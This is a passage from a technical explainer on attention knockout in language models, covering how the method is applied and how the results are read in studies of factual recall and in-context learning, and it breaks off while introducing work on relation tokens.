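# Attention knockout: tracing how facts and in-context labels reach a language model's prediction

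## What has to move between tokens before a language model can answer?

Attention knockout is a method for tracing how information moves through a language model as it predicts the next word. An experimenter prevents one position in the text from using information from another, at chosen layers of the network, and measures how much worse the prediction gets. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to study how models recall facts. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) blocked attention in much the same way to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its input, without further training. Both studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes. *A Mathematical Framework for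 Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares that work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

A simple case of factual recall is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", an example from Geva and colleagues. The right continuation is "Apple". The fact has three parts: a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple).

A simple case of in-context learning is a sentiment prompt with two worked examples, here in the layout of Wang and colleagues but with made-up reviews:

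> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive
> Review: Two hours of tedium. Sentiment: Negative
> Review: I would happily see it again. Sentiment:

Each worked example is a demonstration. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, and the fixed formatting around them ("Review:", "Sentiment:") consists of template tokens. A model that has picked up the task continues with "Positive".

In both prompts, the final token alone barely narrows down the answer, because thousands of words can follow "by" and anything can follow a colon. The information that does narrow it down is in earlier tokens, and the model has to move it to the final position.

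### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models that both 2023 studies examined, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. An uncommon name breaks into several tokens. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we treat each word of "Beats Music is owned by" as one token, so the prompt has five positions.

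The model first replaces every token with a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors: 48 layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Each layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and each sublayer adds its output to the vector already there. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, who leave out bias terms and normalisation, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

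$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention sublayer and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP sublayer. In GPT-2 the MLP sublayer takes its input after attention has made its addition. GPT-J computes the two in parallel from the same input.

Elhage and colleagues named this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added at that position. Information in it persists until a later layer removes it. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at the last position (the final token of the prompt) into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the model to answer "Apple", the final vector at "by" must produce a higher score for "Apple" than for any of the roughly 50,000 alternatives.

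GPT-2 and GPT-J are old and small by 2026 standards, but the basic architecture has changed little. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Llama models have the same additive layers as GPT-2 and GPT-J, but a different normalisation and a different kind of MLP sublayer.

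Because every layer writes into the same stream, a researcher can apply the output layer to a vector from the middle of the network and see which words it ranks highest. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. Its readings are approximate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it assumes the intermediate vector is already in the format the output layer requires, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers tend to rank frequent tokens highest regardless of context. Even a clear reading doesn't establish that the model uses what the vector contains, as *PatchLens* (2026) cautions, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10.

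### How attention works

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run side by side. In each head, three learned matrices turn the vector at every position into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, which is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

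$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Another matrix maps this sum back to the size of the residual stream, and the results from all heads add up to $a_i^{\ell}$.

Suppose one head, at the position of "by", computes scores of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" and "by". The softmax gives "Beats" a weight of about 78%, "Music" about 10.5%, and each of the other three just under 4%. Even a poor match gets a weight above zero. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where a head's information comes from, separately from the value and output matrices, which determine what that information is.

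The sums run only over positions up to $i$. The model enforces this with a causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the scores of all later positions before the softmax, so their weights are zero. (Attention knockout blocks earlier positions in the same way.) Because "Music" comes before "is owned by", the vectors at "Music" are identical whether the rest of the prompt is about the owner, the founder or the headquarters. In the sentiment prompt, the vectors at "Positive" can contain information from the first review, but not from the second demonstration or the review that still needs a label. Wang and colleagues used this property to compute the vectors at the label words once and store them for reuse.

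Geva and colleagues treat each attention weight as a weighted edge in a graph whose nodes are the token positions. An attention edge connects one position to another that it receives information from in a given layer. A five-token prompt has 15 edges in each layer, counting the edge from every position to itself, and 720 across all layers of the 48-layer GPT-2.

### The only channel between positions

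Attention is the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. The MLP sublayer, the normalisation steps and the output layer all transform each position's vector separately. Geva and colleagues therefore base their method on the idea that if information about an earlier token is critical to the answer, some attention edge must have transmitted it.

In a model without edges between different positions, the vector at "by" would depend only on the token "by" and its place in the sequence, so the model would predict the same continuation for every five-word prompt ending in "by". Elhage and colleagues analyse the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, and show that it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

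Attention must carry information between tokens, but this argument doesn't establish what information it carries. The prompt doesn't state that Apple owns Beats Music, so the model has to supply that fact from its parameters, and it could do so in different places. Attention might carry only the company's identity to "by", where later MLP sublayers would supply the owner. Or earlier layers might already have written "Apple", along with much else, into the vector at "Music", so that attention only has to fetch it. In the sentiment prompt, the model might use the last position to compare the new review with the two old ones and then look up the matching label, or to read label words whose vectors already contain information from their reviews.

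The argument also doesn't determine the route. Information about the subject can go straight from "Music" to "by", or it can pass first to "owned" in one layer and from there to "by" in a later one. Even a tiny prompt has many possible routes, because at each layer a piece of information can either stay where it is, in the residual stream, or move to a later position. Through 48 layers, there are 19,600 routes from "Music" to "by", and only 48 of them use a single direct edge. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, formalize this idea with an upper bound on the influence of one token on the final vector at another. The bound sums over all such routes, weighting each in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it.

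### Why the weights themselves are weak evidence

A model computes its attention weights explicitly, and anyone can print them out, but the important edges often don't have large weights.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. What position $j$ adds to a head's output is the weight multiplied by the value vector, and value vectors differ in length and direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of $j$ to the output $o_i$ as

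$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

with $\tilde{v}_j$ standing for the value vector after the output matrix. The first factor is the attention weight, the second the relative length of the value, and the third its agreement in direction with the total. In the example above, if the value at "Beats" had length 0.1 and the value at "Music" length 5, the 78% weight would add a vector of length 0.08 and the 10.5% weight one of length 0.53. If a value points against the sum of the others, a larger weight on it even reduces the output.

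Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Over all tokens, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution. Without the first token of each text, it explained 45%, and weight and direction together explained 83%. In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, they also deleted the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, and recorded how much worse the models became at predicting text. Raw attention weight was the worst guide to which tokens mattered.

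The first token causes so much distortion because it is usually an attention sink, a position that receives the attention a head does not use elsewhere. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced the effect to the softmax. The attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and the surplus goes to the first tokens, which every later position can read.

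Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token in Llama 3.1 405B. In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured an average of 56% in layers 4 to 11, and the figure changed little when they erased that token's identity. Yet the value vectors at this position are much shorter than elsewhere, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token is "Beats", so a heavy attention weight from "by" to "Beats" would be poor evidence that the model is using the company's name.

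A sink still affects the model's predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, Llama's predictions got steadily worse. A position can evidently matter to the computation without passing on anything about the word there, which also complicates blocking experiments.

Doubts about attention weights predate the current models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the turn towards intervention to two 2019 studies. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. Serrano and Smith showed that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes did great damage. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could still have some explanatory value despite these findings. Much of the dispute concerned classifiers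 that read a whole text at once, so it was unclear how far it applied to models that predict the next token.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested models of the latter kind. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24%. The predictions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama stayed essentially the same. However, they applied the same bonus to every head and layer, used only two random seeds for the Llama test, and confirmed the extra attention only over short distances. The result shows that a measurable shift in attention can leave the output essentially unchanged, but it doesn't rule out that particular edges matter.

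A better formula for contribution would not settle the matter either, because it describes one layer's output. Later layers may not use what an edge has delivered, or may cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what others have written. The direct way to test whether the answer "Apple" depends on the edge from "Music" to "by" at layer 30 is to remove that edge, run the model again, and see whether the prediction changes.

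For "Beats Music is owned by", such experiments investigate at which layers the final token, "by", needs information from the subject and relation tokens, and whether that information already includes "Apple". For the sentiment prompt, they investigate where the label reaches the prediction, and whether the final "Sentiment:" gets it from the label words, the reviews or the template tokens in between.

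## How is an attention edge blocked, and how is the effect measured?

To block an attention edge, Geva and colleagues extend the causal mask, which normally hides only later positions, to earlier positions of their choosing. Let $s_{rc}$ be the score that a head computes when position $r$ reads position $c$, and $M_{rc}$ the mask entry for that pair. The attention weight is then

$$\alpha_{rc} = \frac{\exp(s_{rc} + M_{rc})}{\sum_{n \le r} \exp(s_{rn} + M_{rn})}$$

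The mask entry for each position up to $r$ is normally zero, which has no effect. To stop $r$ from attending to $c$, the experimenter changes the entry for that pair to $-\infty$ in every head of the chosen layer. The softmax numerator for $c$ becomes zero, the matching term drops out of the denominator, and $r$ receives nothing from $c$ in that layer.

Papers differ in how they name the two ends of an edge. Geva and colleagues use "source" for the position that attends and "target" for the position it attends to. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reverse these terms in *Direct or Mediated?*, a study of language models that take audio as input.

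### The procedure step by step

For each model, Geva and colleagues used a random sample of prompts that the model completed correctly from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. The sample had 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. For each prompt, they ran the model once without changes and recorded the predicted token and its probability $p$. That token may be only the start of the attribute, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

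Suppose GPT-2 gives "Apple" a probability of 0.5 after "Beats Music is owned by" (an invented figure). The reading position is the last one, "by", and the positions it may no longer read are those of the subject, "Beats" and "Music". The experimenter blocks both edges in every head of nine consecutive layers, say 16 to 24, runs the model again and records the new probability of "Apple", $p'$. The result is the relative change:

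$$\Delta = 100\% \times \frac{p' - p}{p}$$

If the probability falls to 0.2, the change is −60%. The experimenter plots this value at layer 20, the centre of the window, then moves the window up by one layer and repeats the run until every layer has a point.

```
for each prompt the model completes correctly:
    run the model; store the predicted token and its probability p
    for each layer m:
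        window = the k layers centred on m
        run the model again, and in every head of every layer in window:
            score[last, c] = -infinity   for each blocked position c
            weights = softmax(scores)
        p_new = new probability of the stored token
        change[m] = 100 * (p_new - p) / p
average change[m] over the prompts and plot it against m
```

Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They plotted one curve for the subject, one for the other tokens before the last ("is" and "owned" in the example), and one for the edge from the last position to itself. For GPT-2, three curves over 48 layers and 1,209 prompts come to about 174,000 runs with blocked edges.

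Earlier positions never attend to the last one, so blocking the last position's edges changes only the vector at "by". Blocking the edge from "by" to itself stops the attention heads from adding a transformed copy of that vector, but the residual stream still carries the vector from layer to layer. Even the third curve therefore doesn't show what happens without it.

### What happens to the other weights

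Suppose that in one head the last position gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.1 to itself. The exponentials of the three scores are then in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Masking the subject before the softmax changes the ratio to 6 : 0 : 1. An experimenter could also let the softmax finish and then set the subject's weight to zero, with a different result:

| | First token | Subject | Last token | Sum |
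|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unblocked | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Masked before the softmax | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both versions remove the subject's contribution, which is 0.3 times its value vector. Masking also redistributes the freed weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, so the first token gains 0.257 and the last gains 0.043. If the blocked positions had a total weight of $\beta$, masking multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-\beta)$. An appendix to *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) also derives that the two kinds of mask are equivalent up to this normalisation factor.

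Suppose a head has output $o$ and gives attention weight $\beta$ to a blocked token with value vector $v$. Zeroing the weight after the softmax gives $o - \beta v$, while masking the score before the softmax gives $(o - \beta v)/(1-\beta)$. The two results point in the same direction, but the masked one is longer by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. This factor is 1.03 when $\beta = 0.03$, so the choice hardly matters, but it is 1.43 when $\beta = 0.3$ and 5 when the blocked token is an attention sink with 80% of the attention. Because $\beta$ differs from head to head, the sum over all heads can differ in direction as well as length.

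Both masking and zeroing have drawbacks. Masking before the softmax keeps the head's output a weighted average of value vectors, as in normal operation, but the other tokens count for more than they did. Zeroing leaves the other tokens' contributions unchanged, but the weights no longer sum to one, which never happens in an unmodified model. Zeroing also leaves the block slightly incomplete, because the subject's score is still in the softmax denominator, so the remaining weights depend on how well the subject matched the query. Masking removes this dependence.

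Geva and colleagues wrote that zeroing value vectors, which has the same effect on a reading position as zeroing its weights after the softmax, is equivalent to their own method. The two methods let through nearly the same information, but their side effects can be very different. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared the two edits in a robot-control model whose first input token behaves much like an attention sink. They measured how far the planned movements deviated from those of the unmodified model, over 15 starting situations. The median deviation was 0.036 when they masked the token and 0.238 when they zeroed its value. Both edits remove the same value vector, so the rescaling of the other weights under masking must have offset most of the damage. They tested one version of one model, which produces movements rather than text, but the same arithmetic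 applies to a language model.

The distinction also affects how to read the in-context learning study. Wang and colleagues isolated each label word by setting its attention weights on all earlier positions to 0 in every head. They don't say whether they rescaled the remaining weight. Their formula for a separate method, which strengthens attention to label words, changes those weights after the softmax without changing the others, but they may have handled blocking differently. The difference could be large, because an isolated label word can attend only to itself. If its weight on itself was 0.1, masking raises that to 1, while zeroing leaves it at 0.1.

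### One layer, a window or all layers

The edge from "Music" to "by" exists in every layer, so the experimenter must choose how many layers to block it in at once. Blocking it in a single layer locates the effect most precisely, but the same information may pass through the edge a layer earlier or later. Geva and colleagues therefore block it across a range of layers, covering just under a fifth of the network in both models.

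Blocking a window of layers makes it harder to tell which layers matter. Neighbouring points on a nine-layer curve share eight of their layers, so a steep drop at layer 20 means that edges somewhere between layers 16 and 24 matter, perhaps only in combination. Wider windows also tend to cause larger drops, which makes the size of a drop hard to compare between studies. Studies may also number their windows differently. Zhang and colleagues also use five-layer windows but label each by its first layer, so their point for layer 20 covers layers 20 to 24, while a window centred on layer 20 covers 18 to 22.

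Blocking an edge in all layers tests whether the reading position needs direct access to the other position, but not in which layers. A compromise is to block the edge from a given layer onward. If the prediction holds, the reading position either already had the information it needed by that layer or never needed the edge, and blocking the earlier layers can distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues used this approach, isolating the label words in the first five layers or the last five, and then varying the number of layers.

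### Which positions, which prompts and which controls

Blocking attention to the subject from only the last position tests whether information moves directly between them. In "Beats Music is owned by", this removes two edges per layer, but information can still reach the last position through "is" and "owned". Blocking attention to the subject from every later position removes six edges per layer, so no information can leave the subject in those layers. If an experimenter did this in all 48 layers of GPT-2, the model would have to make the same prediction for every two-token subject. A small effect from removing the two direct edges and a large one from removing all six would indicate that the information passes through "is" and "owned".

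Zhang and colleagues used such comparisons to separate direct from indirect routes in four audio models. They blocked attention from the answer tokens to the audio, from the prompt text to the audio, and from the answer tokens to the prompt text. The direct edges from answer to audio were consistently important when the models transcribed speech. When the models answered questions about a recording, blocking those edges had less effect than blocking either half of the route through the prompt. Testing only the direct edges would therefore have understated how much question answering depends on the audio.

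Testing only prompts that the model completes correctly restricts the analysis to predictions in which the model extracts an attribute, as Geva and colleagues explain in the notes to their code. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that if the model was wrong to begin with, it is hard to interpret how blocking a route affects its answer. However, the results then describe successful recall and may not apply to the model's errors. Also, because every prompt in the sample starts from a favourable prediction, almost any disturbance will tend to make that prediction worse.

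For the second problem, an experimenter needs a control, such as blocking the same number of randomly chosen edges. Wang and colleagues compared isolating label words with isolating randomly chosen non-label words in the same layers. Matching the number of edges isn't always enough, because the disturbance from masking depends on how much attention the blocked edges had, and random edges usually have little. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position substantially reduced the probability regardless of which token was there, so they repeated their experiment with those edges open. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first position is part of the subject, so an ordinary block on the subject also blocks attention to that position.

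A control can also establish what counts as a small effect. Zheng and colleagues replaced the value vectors at the first and last steps of a 50-step movement plan with ones from another scene, which reduced the robot's success rate by 3.6 percentage points. In the control, the same replacement at two steps near the start reduced it by 28.4 points. They acknowledge that this comparison is imperfect. The robot carries out only the first five steps before it plans again, so it would have used both steps near the start but not the last step of the plan.

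### Probability, accuracy and agreement

The relative change in probability can show effects too small to alter the answer, but it is easy to overinterpret. A change of −60% can mean a fall from 0.9 to 0.36, after which "Apple" may still be the most likely token, or a fall from 0.05 to 0.02. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is +400%, so a few prompts with low starting probabilities can distort an average.

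Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model still gives the right answer. It is easier to interpret, but it shows no effect when a model becomes much less certain without changing its answer. On a sample of correctly answered prompts, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. In multiple-choice tests it has a floor, since a model that guesses among four options is still right about a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy for questions and word error rate for transcription, and reversed the subtraction for the error rate so that a positive number always means damage.

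The third option is to compare the blocked output with the unblocked output and ignore the right answer. This suited Wang and colleagues, because the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 classified only 51.9% of their test inputs correctly on average. Keeping only the correct ones would have discarded about half of the data. They defined two measures:

- Label loyalty is the percentage of inputs for which the model chooses the same label with and without the block.
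- Word loyalty compares the five most likely tokens in the whole vocabulary before and after. It is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens on the two lists together, so two lists that share four of their five tokens score 4/6, or 67%.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why they needed both measures. For one news article, the unblocked model's five most likely tokens were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After they isolated the label words in the first five layers, the top five were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The two lists share no tokens, so word loyalty is zero. But "World" still scored higher than the other three labels, so label loyalty is at its maximum.

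Some label loyalty is also expected by chance. The four datasets have two, six, four and four labels, so a model that picked labels uniformly at random would agree with its earlier choices 29% of the time on average. A label loyalty of 44% is therefore much closer to chance than it looks. Agreement measures also don't show whether the block helped or hurt, because loyalty falls both when the block corrects a mistake and when it causes one.

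### How attention knockout differs from related methods

Value zeroing is the method most similar to attention knockout. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of a layer, leaving the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. They then measured the cosine distance between the layer's original and altered outputs at another token $i$. This tests how much one layer's output at token $i$ depends on token $j$, whereas attention knockout tests whether the final prediction depends on the edge between them. The results can differ because a token may strongly affect a layer's output without affecting the prediction.

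Value zeroing finds relevant words that attention weights miss. Mohebbi and colleagues hid "do" in sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" and checked how strongly the model relied on "pictures", which determines the verb form. In BERT, a model that reads the whole sentence at once, value zeroing identified the decisive words better than the other measures they compared. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) also applied value zeroing to models that predict the next token.

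In activation patching, the experimenter saves an internal vector from one run of the model and writes it into another, instead of removing a connection. The coding tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, for example, overwrites the residual stream at one token after layer 6 with a vector saved from a different prompt. In the running example, one could copy the vector at "Spice" from "Old Spice is owned by" into the position of "Music". If the prediction changes from "Apple" to "Procter", the copied vector contains information that determines the owner. Attention knockout can show that "by" depends on information from "Music", but not what that information is.

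*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The method disturbs the vectors of the subject tokens at the input so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores single internal vectors from the undisturbed run to see which ones bring that answer back. Geva and colleagues say that causal tracing shows where information is located, whereas their own method shows where it propagates. For instance, restoring the vector at "Music" might bring back the answer from layer 10 onwards, even though attention doesn't carry information from that vector to "by" until layer 30.

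Head ablation tests whether a particular attention head matters by replacing its whole output with zero or an average, which removes everything the head reads from any token. Attention knockout, as Geva and colleagues use it, blocks attention between one pair of positions in all heads at once, so it can show which route information takes but not which heads carry it. The names don't always reflect this difference. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which repeats an earlier study that scaled the outputs of whole heads, compares that technique to "patching and knockout". Geva and colleagues also use "sublayer knockout" to mean setting the output of an entire attention or MLP sublayer to zero, which doesn't target individual edges.

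## When do the subject and the relation reach the prediction?

In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the last position depends on the relation tokens in earlier layers and on the subject tokens in later ones. Geva and colleagues found this by blocking the last position's attention to these tokens across windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted token by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens before the last position cut it by 35 to 45%, and the largest drop occurred in earlier layers than it did for the subject.

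The figure for the other tokens probably understates how much the prediction depends on the relation. Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject as part of the relation, so in "Beats Music is owned by" the relation is "is", "owned" and "by". But "by" is also the last position, and its own vector stays in the residual stream whatever the experimenter blocks. The block therefore removes only what "is" and "owned" add to the limited information about the relation that "by" already carries.

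The order also limits how the model can combine the subject and the relation. When information from the company's name reaches "by", the vector there can already contain something about ownership. Attention heads could use that to select which information to copy from the name, but the timing doesn't show that they do.

### The same order with other methods

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) repeated the blocking experiment on three sizes of GPT-2, from 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using 672 prompts from CounterFact. All three models depended strongly on the relation tokens in the very early layers and less and less after that. The subject mattered most in what the paper calls the late-intermediate layers. The paper labels each nine-layer window by its first layer, so the same peak appears four layers earlier on its plots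 than on those of Geva and colleagues. Llama 3 and Mistral models had a similar subject peak.

*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same order without blocking any edges. For each layer, it measured how much of the subject's and the relation's influence on the answer passes through the vector at the last position. For the prompt "Given banana, the color of this fruit is", the relation's influence appeared only in shallow layers, and the subject's appeared later, in deep layers.

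An Alignment Forum post, *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, uses causal tracing to estimate the layers at which information moves from the subject to the last position in the 48-layer GPT-2. Causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues, disturbs the input and then restores single vectors. For "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the model gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93, and noise on the tokens of "Eiffel" reduces this to about 0.1. Restoring one vector raises the probability most at the last token of "Eiffel" around layers 10 to 20 and at the last position from about layer 30 onward. Averaged over the post's factual prompts, the information moves at around layers 25 to 35.

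The transfer happens earlier in other completions. The post places it at around layers 7 to 13 for strings the model has memorised, such as ".co.uk", and at around layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases such as "Make America Great Again". This suggests that the subject's late arrival is specific to recalling facts. But the evidence is thin, because there were only about 40 prompts in all and the memorised strings were also easier for the model, which could itself affect the timing.

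### "Beats Music is owned by", layer by layer

Geva and colleagues traced this prompt through both models with gradients, which leave the computation intact. Let $f$ be the score of "Apple" before the final softmax, treated as a function of the vectors at layer $\ell$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the vector $x_i^{\ell}$ gives the change in that score for a small change in each entry of the vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector entry by entry ($\odot$) approximates what each entry contributes. The relevance of position $i$ is the length of the result, scaled so that the five positions sum to one:

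$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_i^{\ell}} f \odot x_i^{\ell} \rVert_2}{\sum_n \lVert \nabla_{x_n^{\ell}} f \odot x_n^{\ell} \rVert_2}$$

In the first few layers, "owned" is relevant to the answer. Its relevance then fades, apparently because attention has already brought its information into the vector at "by". "Beats" and "Music" stay relevant until deep in the network. The relevance of "by" grows and is close to 100% at the last layer, because the output layer uses only the vector at "by".

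The averages over the whole dataset look much the same. The relation tokens matter in the first few layers, and the subject tokens stay relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the network, roughly layer 32 in GPT-2 and layer 19 in GPT-J. The GPT-2 figure is within the range of 25 to 35 from causal tracing. So for much of the network, the information needed from "owned" has already reached "by", while the information about the company is still at the subject tokens.

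Gradients have weaknesses too. They estimate the effect of small changes, which can be very different from the effect of removing something entirely. They also show at which positions relevant information is present in each layer, but not which edges carry it. They are mainly useful here as a check on the blocking results, because they don't disturb the attention weights.

### Wider and narrower windows

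The window size could cause a two-peak pattern, so Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers in each model. The widest window covers 44% of GPT-2's layers and 75% of GPT-J's. The relation's peak came before the subject's at almost every setting, and the drops became larger as the windows grew.

The exception was the relation in GPT-2, where blocking "is" and "owned" in any one layer alone made no significant difference to the prediction. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. The last position might be able to get the same information from "owned" in any of several layers, so blocking one has no effect. Or each layer might deliver a part too small to show up by itself. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but in either case the relation doesn't arrive at a single layer in GPT-2,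 and the drop of 35 to 45% comes from blocking a group of layers.

Wide windows have the opposite problem of disrupting too much of the model. Endy and colleagues varied the window size in Mamba models, which use a recurrent mechanism in place of ordinary attention. Narrow windows produced short, sharp drops at particular layers, while wide ones produced smooth curves. A nine-layer window covered 37.5% of their smallest model and caused so much damage that the model seemed to behave differently from the larger ones. The difference shrank with narrower windows.

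### The first position distorts the numbers

Geva and colleagues saw a drop when they blocked the first position, whichever token was there. This drop affects the main result because the first token always belongs to either the subject or the relation.

The first position is usually an attention sink. According to *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, the last position in GPT-2 spreads its attention fairly evenly in the first eight or so layers, then gives most of it to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* explains that the first token attracts so much attention because its key vectors point in nearly the same direction as the queries from later positions. This more than makes up for the keys being shorter than those of other tokens, which by itself would reduce the score. The first token acts much like a constant bias, and its meaning has little effect on how much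 attention it gets.

The value vectors at the first position are also short, so blocking attention to it removes little content. A large drop in probability can come instead from the rescaling of the other attention weights, so it doesn't imply that the model has lost a fact about the first word.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) found a similar asymmetry when language models recalled lists of items. Disrupting attention to the first token made recall worse across the whole list, most of all for the first item. Disrupting attention at any other position affected recall only of nearby items.

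Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the first token belongs to the subject or to the relation. "Beats Music is owned by" starts with its subject, whereas "The headquarter of WWE is in" starts with part of its relation. The subject mattered in the same range of layers in both groups. But blocking the relation did more damage when it came first, and the damage extended across all layers instead of being concentrated in the early ones. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the relation being in the first position.

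In "The headquarter of WWE is in", the vectors at "WWE" can already contain information about the relation, because "headquarter" comes before it. The model could in principle work out the city at "WWE" and pass it on early. It can't work out the owner at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", because "Music" can't attend to "owned". If the model used this shortcut whenever possible, one might expect the subject's peak to shift with the word order, but it didn't.

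When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, both peaks remained, in the same order, but they were smaller:

| | First position blocked | First position left open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, largest drop | about 60% | about 40% |
| Relation in GPT-J, layers 5–20 | about 20% | under 5% |

If the answer starts with a probability of 0.5, blocking the last position's attention to the subject lowers it to 0.2, or to 0.3 if the last position can still attend to the first token. Leaving the first token visible therefore reduces the drop from 60% to 40%, or by about a third. The 40% may be slightly too low, because a one-token subject at the start of a prompt is not blocked at all, but it is still the better estimate of how much the prediction depends on direct access to the subject.

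The correction reduces the relation's effect in GPT-J by a larger proportion, because most of that effect in layers 5 to 20 came from the first position. The relation's effect still peaks before the subject's after the correction, so the relation must reach the last position mostly in about the first five layers. The correction makes both effects smaller but separates the two stages more clearly.

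It also makes the original percentages unreliable for judging whether the subject or the relation matters more, because how much the first position adds to each depends on how many prompts in the sample start with the subject.

### The last subject token

"Pietro Mennea" has four tokens, and only the last, "nea", can attend to all the others, so Geva and colleagues expected the model to assemble its information about the athlete there. They tested this in GPT-2 by blocking attention from the prompt's last position to every subject token except one.

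Leaving only the first or the second-to-last subject token open typically cut the probability by 50 to 100%, while leaving only the last one open usually preserved the prediction. Direct access to "nea" is therefore usually enough, and access to "Piet" or "Men" doesn't replace it. The earlier tokens still matter indirectly, because identifying the person at "nea" depends on them.

Two details are hard to reconcile with the other results. First, a fall of 50 to 100% is larger than most of the average drops in the main experiment, although this test blocks fewer edges. The range presumably describes individual prompts rather than an average. Second, in a prompt that starts with its subject, leaving only the last subject token open usually means blocking the first position, which should itself disrupt the prediction. Geva and colleagues don't explain why the prediction still tends to survive.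 The contrast between the conditions is large enough for the main conclusion to hold without that explanation, and it shows where to look for the content that the model reads from the subject.

### Where the relation ends up

Most research on factual recall has focused on the subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied causal tracing to the relation in *Relation Also Knows* (AAAI 2025). They added noise to the relation tokens of 1,000 facts, then restored the output of MLP or attention sublayers at one position at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

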